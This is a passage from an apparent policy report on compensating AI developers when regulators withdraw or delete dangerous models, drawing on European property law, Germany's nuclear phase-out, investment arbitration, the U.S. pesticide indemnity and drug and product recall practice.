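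Both texts distinguish *deprivation*, in which the owner loses the property, from *control of use*, in which the owner keeps it under restrictions. Article 17 requires fair compensation for deprivation but mentions none for control of use. The Convention's article does not mention compensation, but judges have read a compensation requirement into it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), a state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, and may pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances. For control of use, the Court treats the lack of payment as one factor in a *fair-balance test*, which weighs the public interest against the burden on the owner.

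A withdrawal order would almost certainly count as control of use, because the court puts the loss of a business license in that category. Deletion is harder to classify. The court treated even Belgium's slaughter of a company's cattle because of brucellosis as control of use, but the company had broken animal health rules. A developer that had broken no rule could argue more plausibly that deletion deprived it of its property.

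In the fair-balance test, judges also consider whether the owner was at fault, whether the state singled the owner out, and whether officials examined the individual case. They can ask whether a milder measure would have worked, so an AI developer could argue that a better filter would have solved the problem. That argument would not help the developer in an American takings case. In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), the authorities kept a man's server for seven and a half months while investigating other people. The court found a violation and noted that they could have copied the data and returned the machine. Officials who seal a dangerous model can't copy it and return it, but they would still have to explain a long delay in testing it.

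### The Scottish fish farms

In August 1994 a viral disease broke out at a turbot farm on the Scottish island of Gigha, and the government ordered the owner to kill all the fish. The owner could sell those that were large enough and looked healthy, but had to destroy the rest. In 1998 another virus reached Hydro Seafood's salmon farms. The company received similar orders and estimated its losses at £14 million. The government refused to compensate either business. A Scottish judge ruled in the turbot case that the lack of any provision for compensation was illegal, and the appeal judges referred both disputes to the EU's highest court.

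In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the European Court of Justice accepted that property is a fundamental right in EU law, but held that owners must accept restrictions in the general interest unless these are "a disproportionate and intolerable interference, impairing the very substance" of the right. Orders to kill fish at diseased farms did not go that far. The orders were urgent and left the owners with their farms, which they could restock sooner once the infected fish were gone. Disease was also an ordinary risk of the business. The fish had already lost much of their value before the government acted, since sick fish could not be sold and nobody could tell which of the others would fall ill.

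The European Court of Justice added that the EU could choose to compensate farmers, as it helped to do for some other animal diseases, but that no general principle required payment in every case.

Much of this reasoning would count against an AI developer, which also keeps its business, can replace the withdrawn model with another, and knows that models can turn out to have unexpected abilities. The point about value applies less well, because a model that can help someone build a weapon may still be selling well when the government issues the order.

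### Germany's nuclear phase-out

In 2002 Germany passed a law to give up nuclear power. The law gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, set no closing date, and let owners transfer unused allowances to newer plants. In late 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by 12 years on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament canceled the extension and set fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. The power companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall filed complaints with Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

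Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the country's nuclear phase-out law in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). It held that an expropriation requires the state or someone else to acquire the property, and nobody had acquired anything from the plant closures. By that definition, deleting a model's weights would not be an expropriation either. The American court in the bump-stock case, by contrast, thought that an order to destroy property could be a taking. However, the German court also required lawmakers to examine with particular care whether an owner needs compensation when the state removes property rights without acquiring them.

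The court also gave parliament unusually broad freedom because nuclear power is a high-risk technology. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) explains that lawmakers could respond to Fukushima, even though it had revealed no new dangers, because the acceptable level of risk is partly a political question. Lawmakers did not have to compensate the companies for the canceled 12-year extension, because the companies had done nothing to earn it and had held it for only a few months.

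Two smaller losses did require a remedy. The first was that RWE and Vattenfall could not use up their 2002 allowances before the closing dates, although their competitors could. Those allowances were compensation for giving up the right to run the plants indefinitely, so the companies had particularly good reason to rely on them. The second was money companies had invested in their plants because they trusted the extension.

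Parliament's first attempt to pay, in 2018, failed. The new law could take effect only once the European Commission approved the payments under its state aid rules or gave a binding statement that they needed no approval, but the Commission's staff sent only an informal opinion. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law had therefore never taken effect and would have been inadequate anyway. The law required companies to try to sell their unused allowances on "adequate" terms before claiming compensation, but did not specify what terms they had to accept. A company that turned down a poor offer therefore risked getting nothing. The court did not object to denying payment to an owner who refuses a reasonable sale, so an AI indemnity could also require developers to limit their losses, provided the requirements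 were clear.

The government and the companies settled in March 2021, ten years after Fukushima. The German Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* puts the total at about €2.428 billion, and DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout* gives the amount for each company:

| Company | Payment | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1.425 billion | Unused 2002 allowances |
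| RWE | €880 million | Unused 2002 allowances and some wasted investment |
| EnBW | €80 million | Wasted investment |
| E.ON | €42.5 million | Wasted investment |

The companies received €33.22 per megawatt-hour for their allowances. RWE had 25.9 million megawatt-hours left, worth about €860 million at that rate, and expected about €20 million more for its wasted investment (RWE 2021). Vattenfall sold some of its allowances to E.ON for €13.92 per megawatt-hour, and the state paid only the difference on those (Bundestag, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs*, 2021). In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits over the nuclear phase-out.

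### Why Germany paid and Scotland did not

Nobody had shown that the fish farmers or the power companies had broken any rule, and both governments were protecting something important. The main difference is that Germany had made specific promises and broken them, while the Scottish farmers had only a general expectation that they could raise and sell their fish. Germany had also treated RWE and Vattenfall worse than their competitors without a good reason. Even so, it paid only for the losses caused by the unequal treatment and the broken promises, and nothing for the much longer operating time the companies lost when it cancelled the extension.

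The two cases also come from different legal systems. If the European Commission ordered a model withdrawn, EU judges would apply the Charter, and the German ruling would only be a helpful example. The developer could ask them to annul the order, but to get damages from the EU it would normally have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, so a lawful withdrawal would rarely lead to payment.

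### Treaty claims by foreign investors

A foreign investor in the developer may also have a claim under an investment treaty. Many countries have signed these treaties, in which each promises not to expropriate the other's investors without compensation. An investor who thinks a government has broken this promise can usually take the claim to a panel of arbitrators instead of the national courts. The investor has to show that a treaty covers it, that it owns a protected investment (shares usually qualify), and that the government expropriated that investment. Expropriation can be *indirect*, meaning that the investor keeps title to the investment but loses most of its benefit.

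Most investment treaties bind individual countries, so a claim would be easier to bring against a national government than against the European Commission. Investors from one EU country generally can't use them against another EU country's government. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, had brought such a claim against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty. Its *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* confirms that it gave up the claim in the 2021 settlement. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such claims.

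Investors whose treaty gives them no right to arbitration may be able to claim one from another treaty. They would rely on a *most-favored-nation clause*, in which a country promises to treat them as well as investors from anywhere else. Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different* reports that the Swedish Supreme Court accepted this in June 2026, though arbitrators remain divided.

The closest precedent for a claim over a dangerous product is *Chemtura v. Canada*. Chemtura, an American company, had a Canadian subsidiary that sold lindane, an insecticide for treating canola seed. In 1998 the manufacturers agreed with Canadian canola growers to stop offering lindane for canola, partly because of concerns about trade with the United States. Canada's pesticide regulator later ended all agricultural uses of lindane. Chemtura claimed $100 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA),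 according to UNCTAD's *Chemtura v. Canada*.

The arbitrators rejected the claim in an award available from the Permanent Court of Arbitration. They asked whether Canada had *substantially deprived* Chemtura of its investment, which both sides agreed was the whole Canadian subsidiary. Lindane products made up about 10 percent of the subsidiary's sales by one estimate and 17.6 percent by the company's own. The subsidiary's sales recovered after 2002, and Chemtura kept control of it throughout. The arbitrators refused to set a fixed percentage for substantial deprivation, because a state might seize one building entirely from an investor that owned many. An AI investor would therefore do better to define its investment as narrowly as the treaty allows.

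The arbitrators also held that the ban was in any event a valid use of Canada's police powers. The regulator had acted within its mandate, without discrimination, and because of growing awareness of lindane's dangers to health and the environment. This second ground could defeat even a claim for a total loss, so it is more favorable to governments than the American rule in *Lucas*. But later arbitrators do not have to follow it, and they might be less willing to side with an AI regulator that relied on one disputed test.

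A government could also defend itself on national security grounds, since some treaties let a country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. The Chinese company Huawei brought a treaty claim after Sweden excluded it from its 5G mobile networks on security grounds. Arbitrators heard the case in November and December 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). Huawei's case is closer to an AI withdrawal than *Chemtura* is in one respect, because Sweden's decision was about what someone might do with the technology in the future.

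### The invented case under a European order

Suppose the invented model was expected to earn 20 percent of its income in the EU, which is $300 million over the year, or $25 million a month. On the first day, the European Commission orders the model withdrawn under Article 93. The developer keeps the weights, still sells the model elsewhere, and uses it internally. It loses the $300 million, about 18 percent of the model's total value of $1.7 billion.

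The developer would probably receive nothing under *Booker*. The order controls the use of the developer's property, protects the public, and leaves most of the business intact. The developer's best arguments would be that the Commission had ignored a milder measure that would have worked, or had left equally dangerous rival models on the market.

The German reasoning helps a developer only if the authorities first gave it an assurance. Suppose the Commission accepts the developer's binding commitment to spend $40 million on safeguards, and in return assures it that the model can stay on sale for the year. After six months, with no new evidence, the Commission orders the model withdrawn. The developer could reasonably ask for the wasted part of the $40 million. It would have a good argument for the remaining $150 million of European income only if it had given something up in return for the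 promise, as the power companies had in 2002. It could not recover both sums in full, because the income would have repaid the spending, and the German court ruled out double compensation.

A foreign investor with 10 percent of the developer's shares would bear about $30 million of the $300 million loss. If the company's models together bring in $6 billion a year, the loss is only 5 percent of that, less than lindane's share in *Chemtura*. Even if the protected investment were a European subsidiary with $1.2 billion of that income, the loss would be 25 percent, probably still too little. A failed claim can also be expensive. Chemtura had to pay the $688,219 cost of the arbitration and half of Canada's legal costs, about C$2.9 million, on top of its own.

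### Transition periods and advance warning

A three-month transition period would reduce the invented developer's European loss from $300 million to $225 million. It would also strengthen the state's defense by reducing the burden on the owner. Canada made this argument in *Chemtura*, pointing out that the company had had time to sell its remaining lindane and had received approval for two replacement products. In the German case, the court thought parliament could have avoided the unused allowances by staggering the closing dates differently, without delaying the final phase-out.

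But nobody should leave a model on sale for three months if it can help someone start a pandemic. A transition period suits less urgent dangers, or cases where the developer can block the dangerous functions at once while customers move their other work to another model.

A warning weakens a developer's claim much more if it comes before the developer invests. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted several times that a state could pay nothing because the owner knew, or should have known, that restrictions might come. In *Fredin v. Sweden* (1991), for example, when the owner began investing, the law already allowed the state to revoke a mining license without compensation after ten years. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so a developer that trains a model in 2026 can hardly call a withdrawal order unforeseeable.

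A warning does less to limit compensation if it comes after the investment. In Germany, protection for new investments ended on March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of a nuclear moratorium, but the state still had to compensate companies for what they had spent before then in reliance on the extension. A public notice that a model is under investigation could similarly limit claims for later spending, such as new computing capacity for European customers. The notice would not cancel an earlier assurance, so officials who tell a developer that its model may stay on sale should say for how long and what evidence would change their minds.

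## What pesticide law pays when a product is banned

Section 15 of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act has provided an indemnity for banned pesticides since 1972. Congress rewrote the section in 1988 after the costs became embarrassing. It is the fullest working example of an indemnity for products that a regulator considers too dangerous to sell.

### How section 15 works

Every pesticide needs a *registration*, a license from the EPA. *Cancellation* ends a registration permanently, but the company can demand a hearing first and usually keeps selling in the meantime. *Suspension* stops sales during that process, but the EPA must first find an "imminent hazard." If there is no time for a hearing on the suspension, the EPA can issue an emergency suspension that takes effect immediately.

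Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnities* section, the government owes an indemnity only when the EPA suspends a pesticide as an imminent hazard and then cancels it. If the EPA cancels a pesticide without suspending it first, holders of stock get no indemnity, but they lose less because the EPA has often let them use up what they have. A company whose product the EPA suspends and later clears also gets nothing. The section does not cover suspensions for failure to submit required safety data.

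A claimant must have owned some of the pesticide just before the EPA notified the registrant, and must have lost money because of the ban. The payment equals the stock's cost to its owner, excluding transport, up to its market value just before the notice. A dealer who paid $100,000 for stock worth $130,000 would receive $100,000, or $70,000 if the stock's value had already dropped to that amount. Because the valuation date comes before the notice, the EPA's announcement cannot lower the payment. The EPA may give owners time to use or dispose of their stock, and it then pays only for what remains.

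The formula leaves out future sales, research costs and factories. The maker still has its recipe and know-how, and it may be able to sell the remaining stock abroad.

Section 15 also contains the original timely-notice condition. A producer forfeits the indemnity if the EPA finds that the producer knew of facts that "in themselves" would have shown the pesticide did not qualify for registration, and kept producing it without giving the EPA timely notice. Read literally, the condition lets a producer keep the indemnity if it either reported promptly or stopped production. A worrying result that was not conclusive on its own would probably not count as knowledge of such facts.

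In its first plan for running the program, published in 1973, the EPA set a stricter requirement. Claimants had to submit a sworn statement that they had not known, or could not have known, of facts that would alert a reasonable person to a substantial question about the product. Even then, a maker could say that it first learned of the danger from the EPA's notice.

### The bills of the 1980s

The House Agriculture Committee added the indemnity to the 1972 pesticide bill to make stricter regulation acceptable to farmers and manufacturers. Supporters argued that people had bought pesticides relying on the government's finding that they were safe, and that the public should pay for protection that benefits it. They also feared that without it companies would stop investing in new pesticides. Opponents warned that the government would end up insuring a vast number of products. The Senate removed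 the provision, but negotiators from the two chambers restored a version of it. Supporters expected cancellations to be rare and the cost low.

The 1972 law covered farmers, commercial applicators, formulators, dealers, distributors and registrants, according to the EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988). On request, the EPA also had to collect the banned stock and dispose of it at public expense.

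The first large claims were over the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and silvex, after the EPA suspended many of their uses in February 1979. The Court of Claims' *A.M. Lewis, Inc. v. United States* (1981) records a settlement of $12,880,842.98 for Chevron Chemical and the distributors and retailers that had bought its silvex products. The fumigant ethylene dibromide (EDB) followed in 1983.

*1988 FIFRA Amendments* (Ferguson and Gray 1989) puts the claims for these chemicals at more than $30 million in total, compared with an operating budget of about $60 million a year for the EPA's entire pesticide program. In October 1986 the EPA suspended dinoseb, a weedkiller linked to birth defects, and officials expected that ban to cost up to $40 million more in indemnities. Disposal for the three bans would cost an estimated $195 million or more.

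Critics argued that a regulator facing such bills would hesitate to ban anything. The House Committee on Government Operations put the argument in the title of its 1987 report, *Soaring Subsidies for Banned Pesticides Stymie Safety Reviews*. At a hearing that year, Representative Synar said that spending on EDB disposal was already compromising the EPA's efforts to find and suspend other unsafe pesticides. He also asked why taxpayers should reimburse the producers of hazardous products in this industry and no other. A 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Frightening Tale of Dinoseb Is Rule, Not Exception*, called the indemnity an insurance policy for defective products that was "unique in American law". That was an exaggeration, since farmers had long received payments for diseased animals that officials ordered killed.

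The argument is plausible, but the record supports only part of it. Ferguson, a lawyer for the pesticide industry's trade association, and Gray, an EPA attorney, noted that most of the money for the early claims eventually came from outside the EPA's operating budget. The EPA also suspended dinoseb while it was still storing EDB that it did not know how to destroy safely. Congress removed most of the cost in 1988, but the next emergency suspension did not come until 2024, according to the American law firm Crowell & Moring's note *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024).

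Slow hearings and legal risk probably held the EPA back as well. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, blamed the hearings and found that cancellations depended on the slowest administrative process in the federal government (ACUS 1993). Emergency suspensions were legally risky. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that the dinoseb suspension was unlawful because the EPA had not properly examined what it would cost growers.

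### What the indemnity bought

The dinoseb ban affected about 300 products, according to a Justice Department brief. Cedar Chemical, one of the makers, first asked for a hearing. By late 1987 its product had been off the market for a year, and its lawyer expected the case to take at least two more years. Cedar agreed not to contest the cancellation, and in return the EPA promised to process its indemnity claim quickly and take its unsold stock. The prospect of payment therefore helped the EPA end the case sooner.

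Farmers and food processors in the Pacific Northwest went to court to keep using the weedkiller dinoseb, although the law entitled them to payment for any stock they held. That payment did not cover the harvest they expected to lose without dinoseb.

The growers' lawsuit also delayed Cedar's payment. Congress had just moved these payments to the *Judgment Fund*, a standing appropriation for judgments and settlements against the federal government. The Attorney General has to certify that a case is final before the Fund pays, and refused to do so while the growers could still appeal. In the Claims Court's *Cedar Chemical Corp. v. United States* (1989), Judge Rader held that the EPA had promised to process the claim quickly but had not promised quick payment. Cedar had to wait and would receive no interest.

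Another settlement shows how the EPA could avoid paying an indemnity. In 1987 Velsicol, the only maker of the termite poison chlordane, agreed to stop making and selling it. The EPA let other companies sell and use the stock they already had, about two months' supply. Environmental groups objected, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the deal in *National Coalition Against the Misuse of Pesticides v. EPA* (1989), because far more chlordane would have reached the market during a contested cancellation. The EPA did not cite the cost of indemnities as a reason. Still, letting customers use up a hazardous product spares the government an indemnity that could run to millions of dollars if it ordered them to stop.

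The D.C. Circuit noted in a footnote that the 1972 rule gave a registrant that was not hiding evidence "every incentive" to keep producing while the EPA tried to cancel its product, because the government would usually reimburse the production cost of any unsold stock. The footnote did not mention that payment also required a suspension, but a company that thought a suspension was likely could still build up stock at little risk.

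### A study of indemnities in general

Congress had considered extending the idea beyond pesticides. In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, it told the EPA to study whether people should be indemnified for losses caused by any law the agency administers. The U.S. Code's *Studies* section required the EPA to estimate the cost of any program it recommended, examine every practical way to finance it, and finish within two years.

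The EPA missed the deadline. In December 1978, *Concerning a Report to Congress*, a notice from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), said that the study would arrive in mid-1979. It appeared in December 1983 as Berick's 47-page *Indemnification report to Congress*.

GAO then reviewed the EPA's study, as the 1976 act required. GAO's *Assessment of the Adequacy of the EPA Indemnification Study* (1984) concluded that the study was five years late but covered the legal and policy issues comprehensively and gave Congress an adequate framework for deciding whether the EPA needed new indemnity programs. The assessment did not settle whether indemnities were a good idea, and GAO was examining the pesticide program separately. Congress cut that program back four years later.

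### Who has paid since 1988

In December 1987, Congress barred the EPA from using that year's appropriations for pesticide indemnities, which moved the claims to the Judgment Fund. In October 1988, Congress changed who could claim indemnities.

| Who holds the banned stock | Under the 1972 law | Since the 1988 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| End users, such as farmers | The government pays | The Judgment Fund pays |
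| Dealers and distributors | The government pays | The company that sold them the stock refunds the price, unless it told them in writing at the time of sale that it would not. If it gave no such warning and is insolvent, the Judgment Fund pays |
| Producers | The government pays | The government pays only if Congress appropriates money for that specific payment in advance |

To pay a producer, the EPA has to tell four congressional committees what it did, why, and how much it would pay, and ask them for the money. Section 15 says that the EPA "shall" pay, but it also forbids payment unless Congress appropriates the money. Ferguson and Gray noted that this ambiguity could lead to lawsuits if Congress refused. A producer deciding whether to disclose a danger can therefore hardly count on being paid.

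The timely-notice condition applies only to the general indemnity, which now depends on Congress, and not to the Judgment Fund payments to end users and dealers. Exempting farmers makes sense because they do not produce the pesticide and have little chance to discover its hidden dangers. But a producer that fails to give timely notice loses only a payment it would probably never have received.

The refund rule for dealers puts the risk on companies that can do something about it. Ferguson and Gray predicted that many dealers would insist on a refund guarantee even for products in no real danger of a ban, which would favor sellers financially strong enough to make that promise credible. A company with a doubtful product would have to offer the guarantee and bear the risk, or sell without one to nervous customers.

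The amendments also ended free disposal of banned stock. The EPA could now order producers to recall it, and the industry had to pay most of the disposal costs.

### DCPA, the first emergency suspension under the new rule

Growers used the weedkiller DCPA, sold as Dacthal, on onions and leafy crops such as kale and bok choy. Its maker, AMVAC, is a subsidiary of American Vanguard, which sued for $25 million over an earlier EPA stop-sale order, according to Courthouse News' *EPA Error Cost It $25 Million, Company Says*.

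In 2013 the EPA told AMVAC to submit more than 20 studies of DCPA by January 2016. One was to examine the chemical's effect on the thyroid, including in the developing young. AMVAC delivered the thyroid study in August 2022, four months after the EPA began proceedings to suspend DCPA over the missing data. The EPA suspended DCPA in August 2023 because other studies were still missing, and lifted the suspension that November after AMVAC had sent enough of them.

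On August 6, 2024, the EPA issued an emergency suspension of DCPA because it could harm the unborn babies of women exposed to it. Growers could return stock they had already bought but could no longer use it. AMVAC then started a return program that refunded distributors, retailers and end users for unopened containers. The EPA canceled the registrations on October 23, which met the last condition for triggering section 15.

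The federal indemnity covers only what AMVAC's refunds did not. According to its claims page, the EPA pays only end users of two products and deducts any refund or other money they received, such as the proceeds of an export sale. It does not pay for transport, or for crops lost because the grower could not use DCPA. Claimants must prove that they had the product on August 6, meant to use it themselves, and lost money. Those who turned down a refund must explain why. The EPA may have the contents of a half-empty container tested in a laboratory.

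A successful claimant must also sign an agreement waiving all future claims against the government arising from the suspension. The waiver seems broad enough to cover a constitutional claim for a taking. The total paid on DCPA claims does not appear to be public, but it is probably small because AMVAC had already taken back unopened stock.

Under the 1972 law, AMVAC could have claimed compensation from the government for its own stock. The timely-notice condition might not have prevented this, despite the years of delay, because it applies to a producer that knows damaging facts, and a company that has not carried out a study does not know the result.

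### Registration with an agreed exit

The EPA has another way to remove a product without paying. It can grant a *conditional registration*, which lets a company start selling while collecting the remaining safety data. The company may have to agree in advance to give up the registration if the data turn out badly.

The EPA registered Bayer's insecticide flubendiamide on such terms in 2008. EPA scientists were concerned that it would break down in water into a longer-lasting chemical that kills small aquatic animals. Bayer agreed to request voluntary cancellation within a week of being told that the EPA had concluded the product posed unreasonable risks.

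In January 2016 the EPA reached that conclusion and asked Bayer to keep its promise. Bayer refused, disputing the science and the legality of the condition. The EPA then moved to cancel the registration because Bayer had broken the condition. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether Bayer had kept its promise, and the EPA did not have to prove in a full hearing that flubendiamide was dangerous. The agency's appeals board upheld the cancellation at the end of July 2016.

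No indemnity was due because the EPA had never suspended flubendiamide as an imminent hazard. Cancellation for breaking a condition of registration is also not one of the kinds of cancellation that qualify under Section 15.

A licensing law for AI models could borrow this arrangement by letting a developer release a model before testing is complete, in return for a promise to withdraw it if the regulator later found a specified danger. But flubendiamide stayed on the market for six months after the EPA asked Bayer to give it up, which is half the selling life of the model in the invented case. An AI license would therefore need to require the developer to stop sales before disputing the regulator's finding.

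### Applying section 15 to a model

Section 15 covers existing stock of a banned pesticide but not its formula. An AI developer that runs its model for customers over the internet has almost no stock, because another copy of the weights costs next to nothing to make. The weights are more like the pesticide's formula and factory combined. If Congress extended section 15 to AI as written, the hypothetical developer would lose $1.5 billion in net income to a withdrawal order and receive almost nothing.

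Customers would fit the rule better. Service that a user has paid for but not yet received is similar to a farmer's unused drum of weedkiller. Someone who paid $240 for a year and lost access after three months would have $180 of unused service. A company that had bought a copy of a model to run on its own computers would resemble the farmer even more closely. But a startup like Legion, which built its product on someone else's model, would be like a grower who loses a crop, a loss that section 15 does not cover.

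If the government guaranteed refunds for prepaid service, a developer that expected a ban could sell as many annual subscriptions as possible beforehand, much as a pesticide maker could build up stock under the 1972 law. Applying the 1988 rule for dealers would avoid most of this problem, because the developer would owe the refunds and the government would pay only if the developer was insolvent.

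A legislature that wanted to compensate the developer could treat the weights as the product and apply the same formula, paying their cost up to their market value. In the invented case the cost is $1.0 billion. The model is worth $1.7 billion on the first day, including internal use, and loses value evenly over 12 months. Deletion would then have these results:

| Date of the deletion order | Value of the model just before | Payment | Loss left with the developer |
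|---|---|---|---|
| First day | $1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | $700 million |
| After six months | $850 million | $850 million | None |
| After nine months | $425 million | $425 million | None |

The cap prevents the windfall that a flat payment of $1.0 billion would give the developer late in the model's life. But the formula leaves the developer with the largest uncompensated loss at the beginning. A developer that reports a danger on the first day loses $700 million, while one that waits six months keeps the income it has already earned and receives the full value of the remaining income. A rule for AI would have to correct this, because the government most wants to hear about the danger on the first day.

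The two-step trigger also works badly for models. Sealed pesticide can often be stored and sold later if the EPA changes its mind, but a developer cannot recover the months a model spends off the market. In the invented case, the developer would receive nothing under section 15 for a nine-month suspension that cost it $1.125 billion, because no permanent ban followed. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 would not have qualified either. Under a rule modeled on section 15, developers would be compensated only when officials confirmed a ban, even though their moral claim is stronger when the ban is withdrawn because the model turned out to be safe.

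The valuation date is worth copying because it would remove the incentive to seal a model and delete it only after it has lost most of its value. Paying from the Judgment Fund also makes sense for AI, and it matters more there because the payments could be larger. The claims that alarmed Congress in the 1980s came to about $70 million, including the estimate for dinoseb. A single payment of $1.0 billion would be 14 times as much, and no safety agency could absorb it. But the statute would have to specify whether the developer receives interest and whether a lawsuit by customers can delay payment, as the growers' lawsuit delayed Cedar's.

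Compensation claims can also help inspectors find what they need to destroy. Before 1988, the EPA used indemnity claims to locate banned pesticides, since holders who wanted payment had to say what they had. Congress later replaced this with a duty to report stocks. For an AI model, regulators could find some copies missing from the developer's records by offering cloud hosts and testing partners a modest payment for each copy they declare and erase, provided that only copies made before the order qualified.

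## Drug withdrawals and product recalls, where the maker usually pays

Pesticides are unusual, because when a dangerous drug or household product leaves the American market, the maker normally bears the loss and often has to refund customers too. The law relies on a duty to report danger and penalties for companies that fail to report it. A legislature that did not want to pay AI developers would probably copy this arrangement.

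### Withdrawing approval from a drug

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. To withdraw that approval later, the FDA must normally notify the company and offer it a hearing. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard, but Secretaries have hardly ever done so. Dangerous drugs usually leave the market because their makers, under pressure from the FDA and lawsuits, stop selling them.

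No statute indemnifies the makers. A takings claim would face the objection that defeated American Vanguard, which was that permission to sell a regulated product is not the seller's property.

A seller may have no claim to compensation even when an official warning was mistaken. In 2008 the FDA linked a salmonella outbreak to fresh tomatoes, then concluded that the tomatoes on sale were not connected to it. Growers sued, alleging that the market had collapsed and "all economic value was lost", according to a Justice Department brief. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation at Iowa State University explains that they lost because the warnings had no legal effect on their property. If an AI regulator publicly called a model dangerous without ordering any action, the developer could therefore lose customers and have no right to compensation.

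A company that disputes a withdrawal can keep selling for years. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. According to JD Supra, it used an accelerated procedure that lets companies sell a drug for a serious condition before trials have fully proved that it works. The maker then had to run another trial. In that trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0 percent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

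The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020. The maker asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and the final decision came in April 2023. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) puts the process at two and a half years. Fortune (2023) reported that Covis Pharma, the last owner, had repeatedly tried to keep the drug on sale while it did more studies. FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) also covered eight applications for generic versions, so the generic companies lost their product too, although the trial was not theirs.

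Makena's main problem was that it did not work, so officials had less reason to hurry than they would with a poison. Still, a process this slow would be useless for AI, because Makena stayed on sale for about twice the hypothetical model's selling life before the hearing began. Unlike the EPA in the Cedar Chemical case, the FDA had no indemnity to offer in return for dropping the hearing. If Congress does not pay AI developers, it should expect them to contest withdrawal orders.

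### What Merck knew about Vioxx

After approval, a drug maker must keep collecting reports of *adverse events*, meaning harm to patients who took the drug, whether or not the company thinks the drug was responsible. If an event is serious (a death or a hospital stay, for example) and the drug's label does not mention it, the company has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA. It must include other events in periodic reports.

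This works well for rare and striking injuries, but less well when a drug makes a common illness more common. Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck launched in 1999, caused heart attacks. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, so doctors had little reason to suspect the painkiller when one of them had a heart attack.

The danger emerged from a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck had the main results in the spring of 2000 and gave them to the FDA, but argued that naproxen had protected the other group. Nobody could rule this out because no patients had taken a placebo. The published article counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. Merck said the other three had come after the cutoff date for the analysis, but the journal's editors later criticized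 the omission.

The FDA added the finding to the Vioxx label in April 2002. Merck was also running a trial to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. This trial compared the drug with a placebo, and 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, about a week after it learned of the results.

Merck had disclosed the first warning, so stricter reporting rules would not have taken Vioxx off the market much sooner. The withdrawal took four and a half years because the company preferred a harmless explanation, the FDA did not force it to test that explanation, and the drug was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year in sales. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the patients' lawsuits. An AI developer with an ambiguous test result will also be tempted to prefer a harmless explanation.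 A reporting duty for AI should therefore come with a power to order a follow-up test, with a deadline and a proper comparison group.

### Section 15(b) and Fast Track

Household products are a closer parallel to AI models than drugs are in one respect, because an American company needs no license to sell most of them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a small federal agency, oversees thousands of types of products and relies heavily on companies to report defects.

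Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, as summarized in GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that *could* create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The CPSC's rules allow about ten working days to investigate an unclear report. A worrying but inconclusive test could trigger this duty, whereas a pesticide maker forfeits its indemnity only if it hid facts that were damning "in themselves".

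The CPSC is slow when a company doesn't cooperate. It can order a recall only after an administrative hearing, and the company can then go to court. GAO found that the agency had brought just six such cases since 2010. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. The product usually stays on sale in the meantime. Even the staff's preliminary determination that a product is hazardous took longer than three months in 78 of the 131 cases from 2016 to 2019 that ended in a voluntary correction.

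Under Fast Track, which began as a pilot program in 1995, a company avoids the preliminary determination if it reports a defect, stops selling the product immediately and is ready to start a recall within 20 working days. It must also offer consumers a refund, repair or replacement. The program gives companies no money, but many want to avoid the determination because they fear that injured customers would use an official hazard finding against them in court.

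The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Fast Track Recall Program* (2017) found that about a third of recall cases went through Fast Track. In the pilot, companies took 14 working days on average to begin correcting the problem. In fiscal years 2014 to 2016, about 96 percent of companies began within 20 working days after the case opened.

These figures probably make the program look more effective than it is. In about 80 percent of cases, the company had stopped selling the product before the CPSC opened a file, so Fast Track may mostly attract companies that had already decided on a recall. The clock also starts when the case opens, so a company that knew about a defect for two years before reporting it and then recalled the product in 14 days would count as a success.

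An AI regulator could offer a similar bargain, but accepting it would weaken any takings claim the developer had, as with other voluntary withdrawals. An indemnity should therefore also cover withdrawals agreed through the fast route.

### Fines and prison

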